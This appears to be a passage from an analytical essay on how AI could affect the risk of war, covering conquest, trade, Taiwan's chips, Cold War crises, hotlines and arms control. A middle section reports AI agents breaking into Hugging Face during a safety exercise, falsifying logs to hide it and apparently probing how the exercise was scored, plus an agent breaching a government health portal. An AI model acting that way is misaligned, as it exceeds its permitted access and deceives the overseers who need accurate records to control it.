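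Crimea, which Russia seized in 2014 with little fighting, had lost only 17% of its population and about 16% of its output, though it too depended on Russian money. An occupier with AI surveillance would still make $9 billion a year from the territory in the table if its output fell by 16%, but would lose $55 billion if output fell by 80%, as it did in Donetsk. AI could therefore increase the gains from conquest more by making a quick seizure possible than by making the occupation cheaper.

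The war in Ukraine also shows that low profits from conquest do not always prevent war. President Putin described the invasion as taking back land that belonged to Russia. A leader who wants territory for that reason may accept an economic loss or underestimate it.

### Trade as a cost of war

The economists Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor studied wars from 1870 to 1997 and found that trade between the warring countries fell by 85%, while their trade with neutral countries fell by 12%. Trade took about ten years to recover. Thoenig (2024), in *Trade in the shadow of war*, compares this with a study of the years after 1950, in which trade between the countries in conflict fell by about 38%. The fall was smaller partly because that study leaves out the world wars and includes minor clashes.

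Losses from reduced trade are significant even compared with the destruction of a world war. Glick and Taylor estimate that the Second World War cost the countries that fought it an average of 6.6% of their output every year from then on. They estimate the loss from reduced trade at 2.5%, which Thoenig calculates raised the cost of the war by roughly a third.

Thoenig's model shows how such losses could affect the chance of peace. As in Fearon's account, talks can fail because of private information: each side knows its own cost of war best and has a reason to understate it. The chance that two countries settle a dispute peacefully is

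s = (D/η)²

D is what both countries together would lose by fighting, as a percentage of their consumption, plus any value they place on peace for other reasons. η is their uncertainty about each other's costs. If D is at least as large as η, they always settle.

If η is 10, and the first country would lose 6% and the second 3%, D is 9 and the chance of peace is 81%. If new technology let each country replace some imports and lose half a percentage point less, D would fall to 8 and the chance of peace to 64%. The risk of a dispute leading to war would nearly double, from 19% to 36%. These numbers are only an illustration, and Thoenig's simulations usually give a far smaller risk of war. But the example shows that a modest loss of trade could matter when talks are already close to failing.

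The same model explains why governments dislike dependence. The country with more to lose has to concede more in negotiations, on average half the difference between the two losses. In the example, the first country gives up 1.5% of its consumption to keep the peace. It could improve its bargaining position by buying from other countries, but that would lower D and make war more likely. Thoenig finds that dependence on a rival's goods tends to prevent war with that rival, but dependence on imports from many countries tends to make war more likely, because a country can replace what it bought from its enemy.

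### Whether trade has kept the peace

Several statistical studies have found that countries that trade more also fight less. In *The Capitalist Peace*, Gartzke (2007) found that economic development, free markets and similar national interests were all associated with fewer military disputes and wars. He argued that these factors also account for the peace that other researchers attribute to democracy.

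Peace also encourages trade, so the cause in such studies may run the other way. *Causes of Peace* deals with this by tracking how trade and conflict affected each other between 1885 and 1992. Trade still reduced disputes, especially those in which soldiers died. But most of the disputes in such data are far smaller than a great-power war, and the two world wars happened in the same period.

Harrison (2011) concludes in *Capitalism at War* that capitalism has probably also lowered the cost of war, though capitalists have not shown a preference for war. AI could have a similar effect if it makes countries much richer. Businesses might have more to lose from war, but governments could also pay for larger forces without raising taxes.

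The standard counterexample is 1914, when Britain and Germany went to war even though they were major trading partners. Norman Angell had argued in 1910 that conquest no longer made economic sense. World trade and conflict have had no simple relationship over the last two centuries. Thoenig notes that both fell between the world wars, that trade rose and conflict fell after 1945, and that trade grew very quickly after 1990 without a clear fall in conflict.

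The political scientist Dale Copeland offers one way to reconcile 1914 with the view that economic ties prevent war. He argues that leaders care less about how much they trade today than about how much they expect to trade in the future. A country that depends on imports has a good reason to stay at peace if it expects them to continue, and a good reason to fight if it expects to lose them. He thinks German leaders before 1914 feared losing access to markets and raw materials. Japan fits his argument better, because it imported most of its oil from the United States and attacked within months of the United States cutting off supplies in 1941.

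The other explanation is that the economic ties of 1914 were a weaker kind. According to Brooks, only 8% of the world's foreign direct investment (ownership of businesses abroad) was in Western Europe in 1914, compared with 43% in 1993. A merchant who loses a foreign customer may find another, but a company that loses a foreign factory may be unable to make its product at all. The First World War is therefore better evidence against relying on trade to prevent war than against relying on shared production.

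Copeland's explanation is more useful for judging AI because it applies to rivals that are already trying to separate their economies. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes a related danger, using the Second World War as its case. If a powerful state can cut off a weaker one's supplies whenever it likes, the weaker state has little reason to trust a promise not to do so, and this commitment problem can lead to war. The problem is worse when the weaker state has only a small sphere of influence and when few institutions restrain the powerful one.

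### Automation and chip controls

AI could reduce trade between rivals by making imports unnecessary. Rich countries buy many goods from abroad because labour is cheaper there, and robots that could assemble phones or sew clothes would remove much of that advantage. AI might also help engineers design products that use fewer scarce materials. In Thoenig's model, these changes would lower D for every pair of countries that now trade these goods.

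Advanced AI could also create new reasons to trade. Faster growth would give people more to spend on foreign goods. The AI industry also depends on suppliers in several countries. American companies design most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines that TSMC uses. A war that interrupted any of these steps would hurt almost everyone who uses AI, and the loss would grow as economies came to rely on AI.

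But if only a few countries control these supplies, the dependence is mostly one-sided. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. It has since tightened some rules and relaxed others. In December 2025, for example, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chip to approved Chinese customers.

The restrictions have opposing effects on the risk of war. They could prevent a sudden shift in military power towards China, which would reduce any American motive for preventive war. But they also encourage China to build its own chip industry, and if that succeeds, China will have less to lose from a break with the United States. Chinese leaders also have reason to expect further restrictions, and Copeland considers such expectations dangerous. Japan's position in 1941 was much worse because its navy could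 not operate without oil, whereas China can run its economy and armed forces without the latest AI chips, at least for now. China's position would be more like Japan's if its leaders came to believe that those chips would decide the future balance of power.

Frequent changes to the rules add to the problem. A country that can rely on access to some chips, even older ones, has something to lose by fighting, but if it expects the next administration to cut off its supplies, it may act as if it had already lost them.

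### Taiwan as a shield and a prize

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims. One view is that this industry protects Taiwan. An invasion would probably stop production, which would harm Chinese companies as well as foreign ones. The United States also has more reason to defend an island whose chips it needs.

The other view is that the chips make Taiwan a more attractive target for conquest. Kosenko and Liberman say its semiconductor industry might tempt China's leader, Xi Jinping. AI makes the industry look more valuable, because a state that controlled Taiwan's chip factories could supply its own data centres and deny chips to its rivals.

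If Brooks is right, China would gain little from running the factories. Many of their engineers might leave. ASML and other foreign suppliers would probably stop sending parts, software and chemicals, and the machines would soon be of little use without them. Even if the buildings survived, China would have captured only one step of a process that depends on several other countries.

Taiwan's chip factories give China a stronger motive to attack if it wants to deny the chips to others. Suppose their production is worth 100 to the United States and 60 to China. If the factories stopped, China would lose 60 but gain 40 relative to the United States. If export controls had already cut the factories' value to China to 20, it would lose only 20 and gain 80 relative to the United States. Controls meant to keep China behind could therefore make the factories less of a deterrent to attack. Giving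 China more access to Taiwanese chips would strengthen the deterrent, but it would also help China's AI industry.

New chip factories in the United States and elsewhere would make Taiwan less valuable to China, but they would also give other countries less reason to defend it, so they could raise or lower the risk of war. Chips alone are unlikely to determine whether China attacks, because China claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC existed. They are more likely to affect when China's leaders think an attack would be worth the risk, and whether those leaders expect the United States to fight.

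### The norm against conquest

The norm against conquest may also have held governments back. Mark Zacher, a political scientist, found that about 80% of wars over territory before 1945 ended with some of it changing hands, compared with about 30% from 1946 to 2000. In *The Internationalists* (2017), the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro trace the change to the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as an instrument of policy. Before the pact, a conqueror could gain a legal right to the land it took. By their count, an average state's yearly chance of suffering conquest fell from 1.33% in the century before the pact to 0.17% after 1948.

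This fall is large, but its timing doesn't show what caused it. Germany, Italy and Japan all conquered territory after signing the pact, and the lasting decline began only after 1945, so nuclear weapons and American power could also explain it.

Dan Altman, another political scientist, used a more complete list of attempts at conquest and found that attempts to take over entire states had become rare but attempts to seize small areas had remained common. The aggressor typically picks a place with few people and no garrison, occupies it quickly, and hopes the other side will accept the loss. Altman concludes instead that states have become more reluctant to start wars than to take land. If he is right, the norm against conquest is partly a result of the long peace and can't explain all of it.

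AI could have its most immediate effect on small seizures of territory. Drones could occupy an empty island or mountain ridge without risking soldiers, and a government might expect its rival not to start a war over destroyed machines. But AI that searches satellite images could reveal the preparations early enough for the defender to send troops, and even a few soldiers there would make the seizure much riskier.

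Russia openly broke the norm against conquest by invading Ukraine, but other states punished it with sanctions. By early 2025, Russia's fossil fuel exports had fallen to just over half their pre-invasion level, according to Kosenko and Liberman, even though China, India and Turkey had become major customers. AI could make such sanctions more effective by tracing the ships and shell companies that Russia uses to evade them. But sanctions work only on a country that needs to trade, so a great power that could automate most of its production would have less to fear from them.

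## How past crises stopped short of war

Deterrence, the poor returns from conquest and the loss of trade all give leaders reasons to avoid war, but in a crisis leaders also need enough time and information to act on those reasons. In four crises, leaders and officers either had enough of both or avoided war without them: the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet false alarm in 1983, the launch of a Norwegian research rocket in 1995 and a collision between American and Chinese aircraft in 2001.

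### Cuba, 1962

President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He kept this secret for six days while his advisers argued about what to do. Many of them at first favoured bombing the missile sites, but he chose a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to turn his ships around. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that they would have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

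Even with this much time, the Americans misjudged a great deal. They thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were more than 40,000, and those troops had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an invasion.

The worst day of the Cuban missile crisis was 27 October 1962. A Soviet missile brought down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers suspected that Moscow had decided to escalate, but Soviet officers in Cuba had given the order without Khrushchev's approval. The Americans had planned to bomb the launch site if this happened, but Kennedy held off. That same day, American ships dropped small explosive charges to signal a Soviet submarine to surface. Washington had told Moscow what the signal meant, but the crew apparently never heard. According to one officer, the captain thought war might have started and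 ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, calmed him down. Other crew members remembered it differently.

Kennedy and Khrushchev communicated mainly by letters sent through their embassies, and one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. The Soviet ambassador in Washington relied on a telegraph company's bicycle messenger to collect his coded cables. Robert Kennedy met the ambassador on the evening of 27 October and privately promised that American missiles would leave Turkey. The next morning Khrushchev announced on the radio that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba, because a broadcast was faster than a letter.

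### The alarms of 1983 and 1995

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. American missiles would take about half an hour to arrive, so he had only minutes to decide. He reported a false alarm because he doubted that a real first strike would begin with only five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radars showed nothing, although any missiles would still have been out of their range. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

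Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors would probably have waited for the radars to confirm an attack. But tensions were very high, because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month. Nobody in Moscow contacted Washington, and the American government did not know that anything had happened.

The second alarm came on 25 January 1995, when Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise from the Norwegian coast. It carried instruments for studying the northern lights, but it looked like an American submarine missile, perhaps one meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase he could use to authorise a nuclear launch. He had less than ten minutes to decide. The operators kept tracking the rocket until they saw that it was flying away from Russia.

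Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews. Analysts disagree about how dangerous the episode was. Russia's relations with the United States were fairly good, and a war was unlikely to start with a single missile.

### The collision of 2001

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Each government blamed the other's pilot. Chinese leaders said that the large, slow American plane had swerved into the fighter, and they probably had little evidence besides their own military's account.

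Neither side was in danger of immediate attack, so diplomats had time to negotiate. They ended the dispute with a letter from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission. Chinese media translated this with a phrase close to an apology, while American officials said they had only expressed regret.

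In each crisis, the judgement that mattered came from a different level. In 1962 it came mostly from the two leaders, in 1983 from a lieutenant colonel, in 1995 from the radar operators and their commanders, and in 2001 from the diplomats. All of them could put off an irreversible step until they knew more.

### Hotlines, rules at sea and launch notices

Letters between the leaders had arrived slowly during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which led the United States and the Soviet Union to set up a hotline in August 1963. It used teleprinters rather than telephones. Written messages gave the leaders time to think, and each side wrote in its own language so that the sender's translators could not introduce mistakes.

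The hotline between Washington and Moscow let leaders send messages quickly and know they were genuine, but those messages could still be threats. Its first serious test was the Six-Day War of June 1967, when the leaders exchanged about twenty messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, American carriers sent aircraft to help it, and President Johnson used the hotline to explain why the aircraft were flying towards the fighting. Two days later the Soviet premier used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance.

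The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in 1972, after years in which their warships and aircraft had harassed each other. It barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and required them to use common signals and warn others about dangerous exercises. The two navies could complain directly to each other and met every year to review incidents. Sean Lynn-Jones, a scholar of international security, called the agreement a quiet success in a 1985 article and found that serious incidents had become less common. It also held during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, when large American and Soviet fleets followed each other closely around the Mediterranean without a serious collision. The agreement could not stop incidents that a government wanted, as in 1988, when Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American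 ships in the Black Sea to challenge their right to be there.

Since 1988 the United States and Russia have also had an agreement to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. China has no such agreement with the United States, though it gave some warning before it test-fired a missile into the Pacific in 2024. The main weakness of these notices, as the Norwegian launch shows, is that they are useless unless they reach the people monitoring for launches. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share warning data, but it never opened.

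A crisis channel also fails when one side does not answer. In 2001 American diplomats and commanders tried for hours to reach their Chinese counterparts after the collision, although the two countries had had a presidential hotline and a maritime safety agreement since 1998. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. China had suspended the maritime safety talks in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives.

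Chinese officials have had a reason for this reluctance besides anger. The United States flies far more surveillance missions near China than China flies near the United States. Rules that make such encounters safer also make the missions easier to continue, so China may see some risk of collision as useful, and a better telephone line won't change that.

Sometimes the state at fault doesn't call the other side. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but India did not publicly admit the mistake until two days later. The missile was unarmed, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

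### How much was luck

These cases can make crisis management look more effective than it is, because a crisis that turned into a nuclear war would not be among them. In 1914, European leaders had about a month between the assassination in Sarajevo and the outbreak of war, and the German emperor and the Russian tsar exchanged telegrams almost until the fighting began. Time and direct communication did not prevent war, partly because the armies' plans depended on mobilising first.

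Four peaceful outcomes are also weak evidence of how likely war was. If each crisis had carried a 10% chance of war, the chance of surviving all four would have been 66%, and at 30% each it would have been 24%. That chance would have fallen below 5% only if the risk per crisis had exceeded about 53%. Participants in the Cuban crisis also disagreed widely about the risk. Kennedy reportedly put the risk of war at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later thought the risk of nuclear war might have been as high as one in a hundred. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy to bomb the missile sites, attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck".

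Acheson was too harsh in crediting the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis to luck. Kennedy chose a blockade and refused to bomb the launch site, and both decisions gave Khrushchev a chance to retreat. Luck is a better explanation for what happened on the submarine, where the outcome may have depended on which officer was aboard. It also played some part in the 1983 alarm, because Petrov knew the warning system well and a different officer might have passed the alarm on. But his superiors could still have checked the alarm against radar.

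The outcomes of past crises depended less on skill and more on luck when people had only minutes to act. If AI shortened the time for decisions, more would therefore depend on luck, or on how well engineers had anticipated the situation.

### Escalation at machine speed

Suppose each side answers every attack with one that is 20% stronger. After 30 exchanges, the attacks are more than 200 times as strong as the first. If officers take an hour to approve each response, this takes more than a day, and either government can call it off. If software responds in two seconds, it takes a minute. But if each response is 20% weaker than the attack before it, the fighting has nearly ended after 30 exchanges, and faster machines end it sooner. Speed doesn't itself cause escalation, but it leaves governments no time to change a response rule that turns out to be wrong.

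The stock market's flash crash of 2010 ended partly because an exchange in Chicago automatically stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, points out in *Army of None* (2018) that no outside authority can impose a similar pause in war. Rivals would have to build pauses into their weapons and trust each other to do the same, although the side that paused might lose the fight.

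The danger depends on what governments automate. Ships already use automatic guns against incoming missiles because people are too slow, and these guns only shoot at objects about to hit the ship. Letting software choose targets on the other side's territory would be much riskier. Most of the decisions that mattered in the Cuban missile crisis and after the 2001 collision between US and Chinese military aircraft took hours or days for political reasons. Faster weapons don't force leaders to decide faster unless they could lose their nuclear forces by waiting.

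AI could also give leaders more time. Kennedy had six days to decide how to respond partly because photographs revealed the missile sites before they were ready. Software that searches satellite images every day could detect a similar build-up weeks earlier, when leaders would have more options.

### Acts that nobody ordered

In 1962 Kennedy had to judge whether Khrushchev had ordered the attack on an American spy plane over Cuba. Autonomous systems make such judgements harder, because a drone may cross a border or open fire without an order from anyone.

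Uncrewed aircraft have also made some incidents easier to contain. When Iran shot down a large American drone in June 2019, President Trump cancelled a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea, in circumstances much like those of 2001. Nobody died or was captured, and the two defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. But people were flying both drones remotely, so the governments at least knew what their own side had meant to do.

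In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke in during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

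The facts of the Hugging Face case emerged slowly. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and press accounts of it, the attack took place on 11–13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the exercise was scored.

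If the target had been a hospital network in China, Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to American computers and found falsified logs, which look like the work of a professional spy. They would have had little reason to guess that a test had caused it. If they had asked the American government on the first day, it could have denied involvement in good faith, and the evidence would later have made that denial look like a lie. A hotline would not have helped during those nine days, because the American officials using it would not have known what had happened.

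An honest government also has trouble proving that an attack was an accident, because a guilty one would say the same. Suppose 90 of 100 such intrusions are accidents and 10 are deliberate. If every government claims an accident, the victim learns nothing from the claim. If reliable records let governments prove their innocence in 80 of the 90 accidents, half of the remaining 20 cases will be deliberate. Records that no agent can alter would therefore settle most incidents peacefully but make a government that couldn't produce them look much more suspicious.

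AI agents have so far caused nothing close to an international crisis. The two known victims were an American company and an ally of the United States, so neither had reason to suspect an act of war.

### False reports and better warning

Leaders can overreact to a false report even when AI plays no part in it. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister read an invented news story in which Israel threatened a nuclear attack, and he replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry answered that the story was fictitious. AI makes convincing fakes easy to make, including videos and imitations of a leader's voice. In May 2023 a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread widely and briefly lowered American share prices, until the local fire department said there had been no explosion.

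It would be much harder to get a fake message onto an encrypted government line than onto social media. The more likely danger is that a fake angers the public or reaches a commander who can't check it with the capital. Forgery can also discredit real evidence. After the 2023 drone collision, Russia denied that its fighter had touched the drone, and the United States published video from the drone's camera supporting its account. Such footage will be less persuasive once people know how easily software can produce it, unless the other side can inspect the original data.

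The drone's video still shows how monitoring can disprove a false report. In 2001 neither side could show the other what had happened in the air. Cameras, radar and commercial satellites now record far more, and AI can search and compare those records within minutes. A government accused of massing troops could point to images from several independent companies.

AI could also reduce false alarms like the one in 1983 by checking one kind of sensor against another. Suppose a warning system detects almost every real attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Better software might reduce that to one day in 10,000. The table gives the chance that an alarm is real.

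| Chance of an attack that day | Alarm from the old system | Alarm from the better system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (normal times) | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (severe crisis) | 50% | 91% |

In normal times, the better system would raise a tenth as many alarms, but nearly all of them would still be false. In a severe crisis, its alarms would be much more convincing, so the remaining false ones would be more dangerous. Rare events like the clouds that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm may also be missing from its training data. Better warning makes peace safer if governments use it to wait for a second source, but less safe if they use it to justify a faster launch. Much depends on whether officers would question the system's alarms, as Petrov did. Researchers have studied this in experiments on trust in machine advice.

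Better translation is a smaller but more certain improvement. AI can give leaders and junior officers a usable translation in seconds, which would help the crews of two ships who don't share a language. For the most delicate messages, however, a perfect translation could do harm. The 2001 letter ended the dispute partly because each government could read it in its own way.

### The American–Chinese channel for AI incidents

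The United States and China have begun to create a channel for accidents involving AI. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported on 26 September. (American officials call the technology "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers, although the agreement covers present systems as well.)

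The announcement of a US-China communication channel for AI incidents left out most of what made earlier agreements work. It gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

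Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for an alert would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA he expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would have covered an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, while Chan's might not have. A low threshold would produce more alerts and give both sides practice at handling them, but governments would be more reluctant to accept it because each alert could expose what their companies' systems can do.

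Triolo also said that both governments would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them. The Hugging Face case supports him, but reporting rules are not enough. OpenAI could not have reported its agents' role before discovering it, so companies would also have to monitor their agents closely enough to notice an intrusion within hours.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared testing methods could make accidents less frequent, whereas the channel can help only after an accident.

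Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency said only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. They also still have to decide which actions count as major. Requiring human approval would slow the exchanges that could lead to a flash war, but only if the person had enough time to refuse.

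The next round of the AI dialogue was due by the end of November. The two sides set it for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. As of early December, neither government appears to have confirmed that it took place. The dialogue may be as vulnerable to political quarrels as earlier channels were. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

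The older military channels were more active. Officials responsible for crisis communications met in Washington on 2–3 November, and the maritime safety group that China had suspended in 2022 met in Shanghai on 18–20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The group also reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The two militaries were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, and The Korea Times attributed the slow progress to disagreements within the American government.

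## The arms control record

Arms control has to work before a confrontation begins, unlike hotlines, by changing the weapons rivals own and what they know about each other's forces. Most of the evidence on whether it works comes from nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, the last major one of which expired in February 2026. AI could help governments verify compliance with a new nuclear treaty, but compliance with limits on AI itself would be much harder to verify.

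### How limits on weapons could prevent war

Some weapons give an advantage to the side that strikes first, and a treaty can remove them. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles in silos, every missile carries ten warheads, and one warhead has a 90% chance of destroying a silo. An attacker that aims two warheads at each silo uses only 20 missiles and leaves its rival with about one missile. If a treaty allowed only one warhead per missile, the attacker would have to fire all 100 missiles to destroy about 90. The rival would still have about ten and the attacker none, so neither side would gain by firing first, even though each started with as many missiles as before the treaty.

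Treaties can also show each side what weapons the other has. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful, but the United States had already begun a large build-up.

Finally, a weapons limit that both sides can verify slows an arms race, because neither has to build more in case the other does. It may also prevent the sudden shifts in power that tempt a declining state to start a war before it grows weaker.

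Nuclear treaties have clearly removed weapons, but nobody can observe the wars that might have happened without them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) therefore overstates the evidence when it claims that nuclear agreements have demonstrably made war less likely.

### Three nuclear treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of missiles, and New START limited the long-range weapons that could reach the other side's homeland. The New START limits below come from Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

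| Treaty | Limits | How each side checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM (signed 1972) | Two defence sites each, reduced to one in 1974, with up to 100 interceptors per site | Satellites and other remote monitoring | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF (signed 1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, with permanent teams outside one factory in each country | The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile |
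| New START (signed 2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | Up to 18 inspections a year, plus regular exchanges of data | Inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |

The ABM Treaty protected each side's ability to retaliate by allowing so few interceptors that neither government could hope to stop the hundreds of warheads that would survive a first strike. Both also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But the treaty did little to slow the race in offensive weapons. An agreement signed on the same day froze the number of missile launchers without limiting warheads. Both sides therefore went on adding warheads to each missile, which increased the reward for striking first.

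The Soviet Union violated the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. Remote monitoring was enough in this case because nobody can hide a radar the size of a large building. The United States eventually left the treaty because it wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea, not because of the violation. Russia then abandoned START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead but had never taken effect.

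The INF Treaty is the arms control agreement most likely to have made a crisis safer. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, including American missiles in West Germany that could have hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. Removing those missiles gave Soviet leaders more time to check whether a warning of attack was real.

Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors had to distinguish between two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors used a detector to measure the neutrons coming from the missile. They could tell which missile it was without opening it or learning how the warheads worked.

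New START allowed inspectors to visit a base at short notice, choose a missile and count its warheads, which the hosts could cover. American and Russian teams carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020, and the inspections never resumed.

### Whether treaties follow good relations

The British-American strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is possible only between states that hardly need it, because rivals that might really fight can't agree on limits and those that can agree have usually stopped expecting a war. John Mueller makes a similar point with the example of warships on the Great Lakes.

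The history of the INF Treaty partly supports Gray. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that a joint statement by the American and Soviet leaders in 1985, that a nuclear war could not be won, prepared the ground for the treaty. Their 1986 summit in Reykjavik failed because they disagreed about American missile defence. The treaty became possible in 1987, once Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, stopped insisting on limits to missile defence. The naval treaties between the world wars support Gray more strongly. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed in 1922 to limit their battleships, but Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and in 1941 it attacked the other two.

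Other dates fit his argument less well. President Nixon signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow less than three weeks after he ordered the navy to mine the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Inspections under New START continued for six years after Russia seized Crimea. Both governments evidently valued the information from inspections enough to continue the arrangement after relations worsened, though it did not survive the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

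Gray is therefore more convincing about how treaties begin than about what they do afterwards. Governments need some interest in restraint before they will sign, but a treaty can then preserve limits and contacts that they could not negotiate again once relations had worsened. An AI agreement between the United States and China could probably steady a tolerable relationship in the same way, but not save one that was already collapsing.

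### After New START

No binding agreement has replaced New START, so the United States and Russia have no agreed limits on their long-range nuclear weapons. Such limits had existed since the early 1970s, apart from short gaps between treaties.

Russia offered to keep the limits on warheads for another year if the United States did the same. Moscow says it received no reply, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

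Some governments want nuclear arms control talks to include countries that don't want to join. China refuses to negotiate reductions because the United States and Russia still own about 86% of the world's nuclear warheads. Russia wants any new talks to take account of British and French weapons. In March 2026, France announced that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size, VietNamNet reported.

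On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, repeated the 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and did not mention a treaty, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

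The end of New START has affected the limits on weapons more than the flow of information, because inspections had stopped six years earlier and the United States and Russia already relied mainly on their own intelligence. The immediate danger is that each can now take warheads out of storage and put them on missiles with room for more. Satellite images can't show how many warheads a missile carries, so each side may assume the other has added them.

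### Why agreements are rare

Like war, arms races waste money, since both sides could be just as safe with fewer weapons. Yet limits on weapons are much rarer than arms races. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained this in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020): inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help the rival attack.

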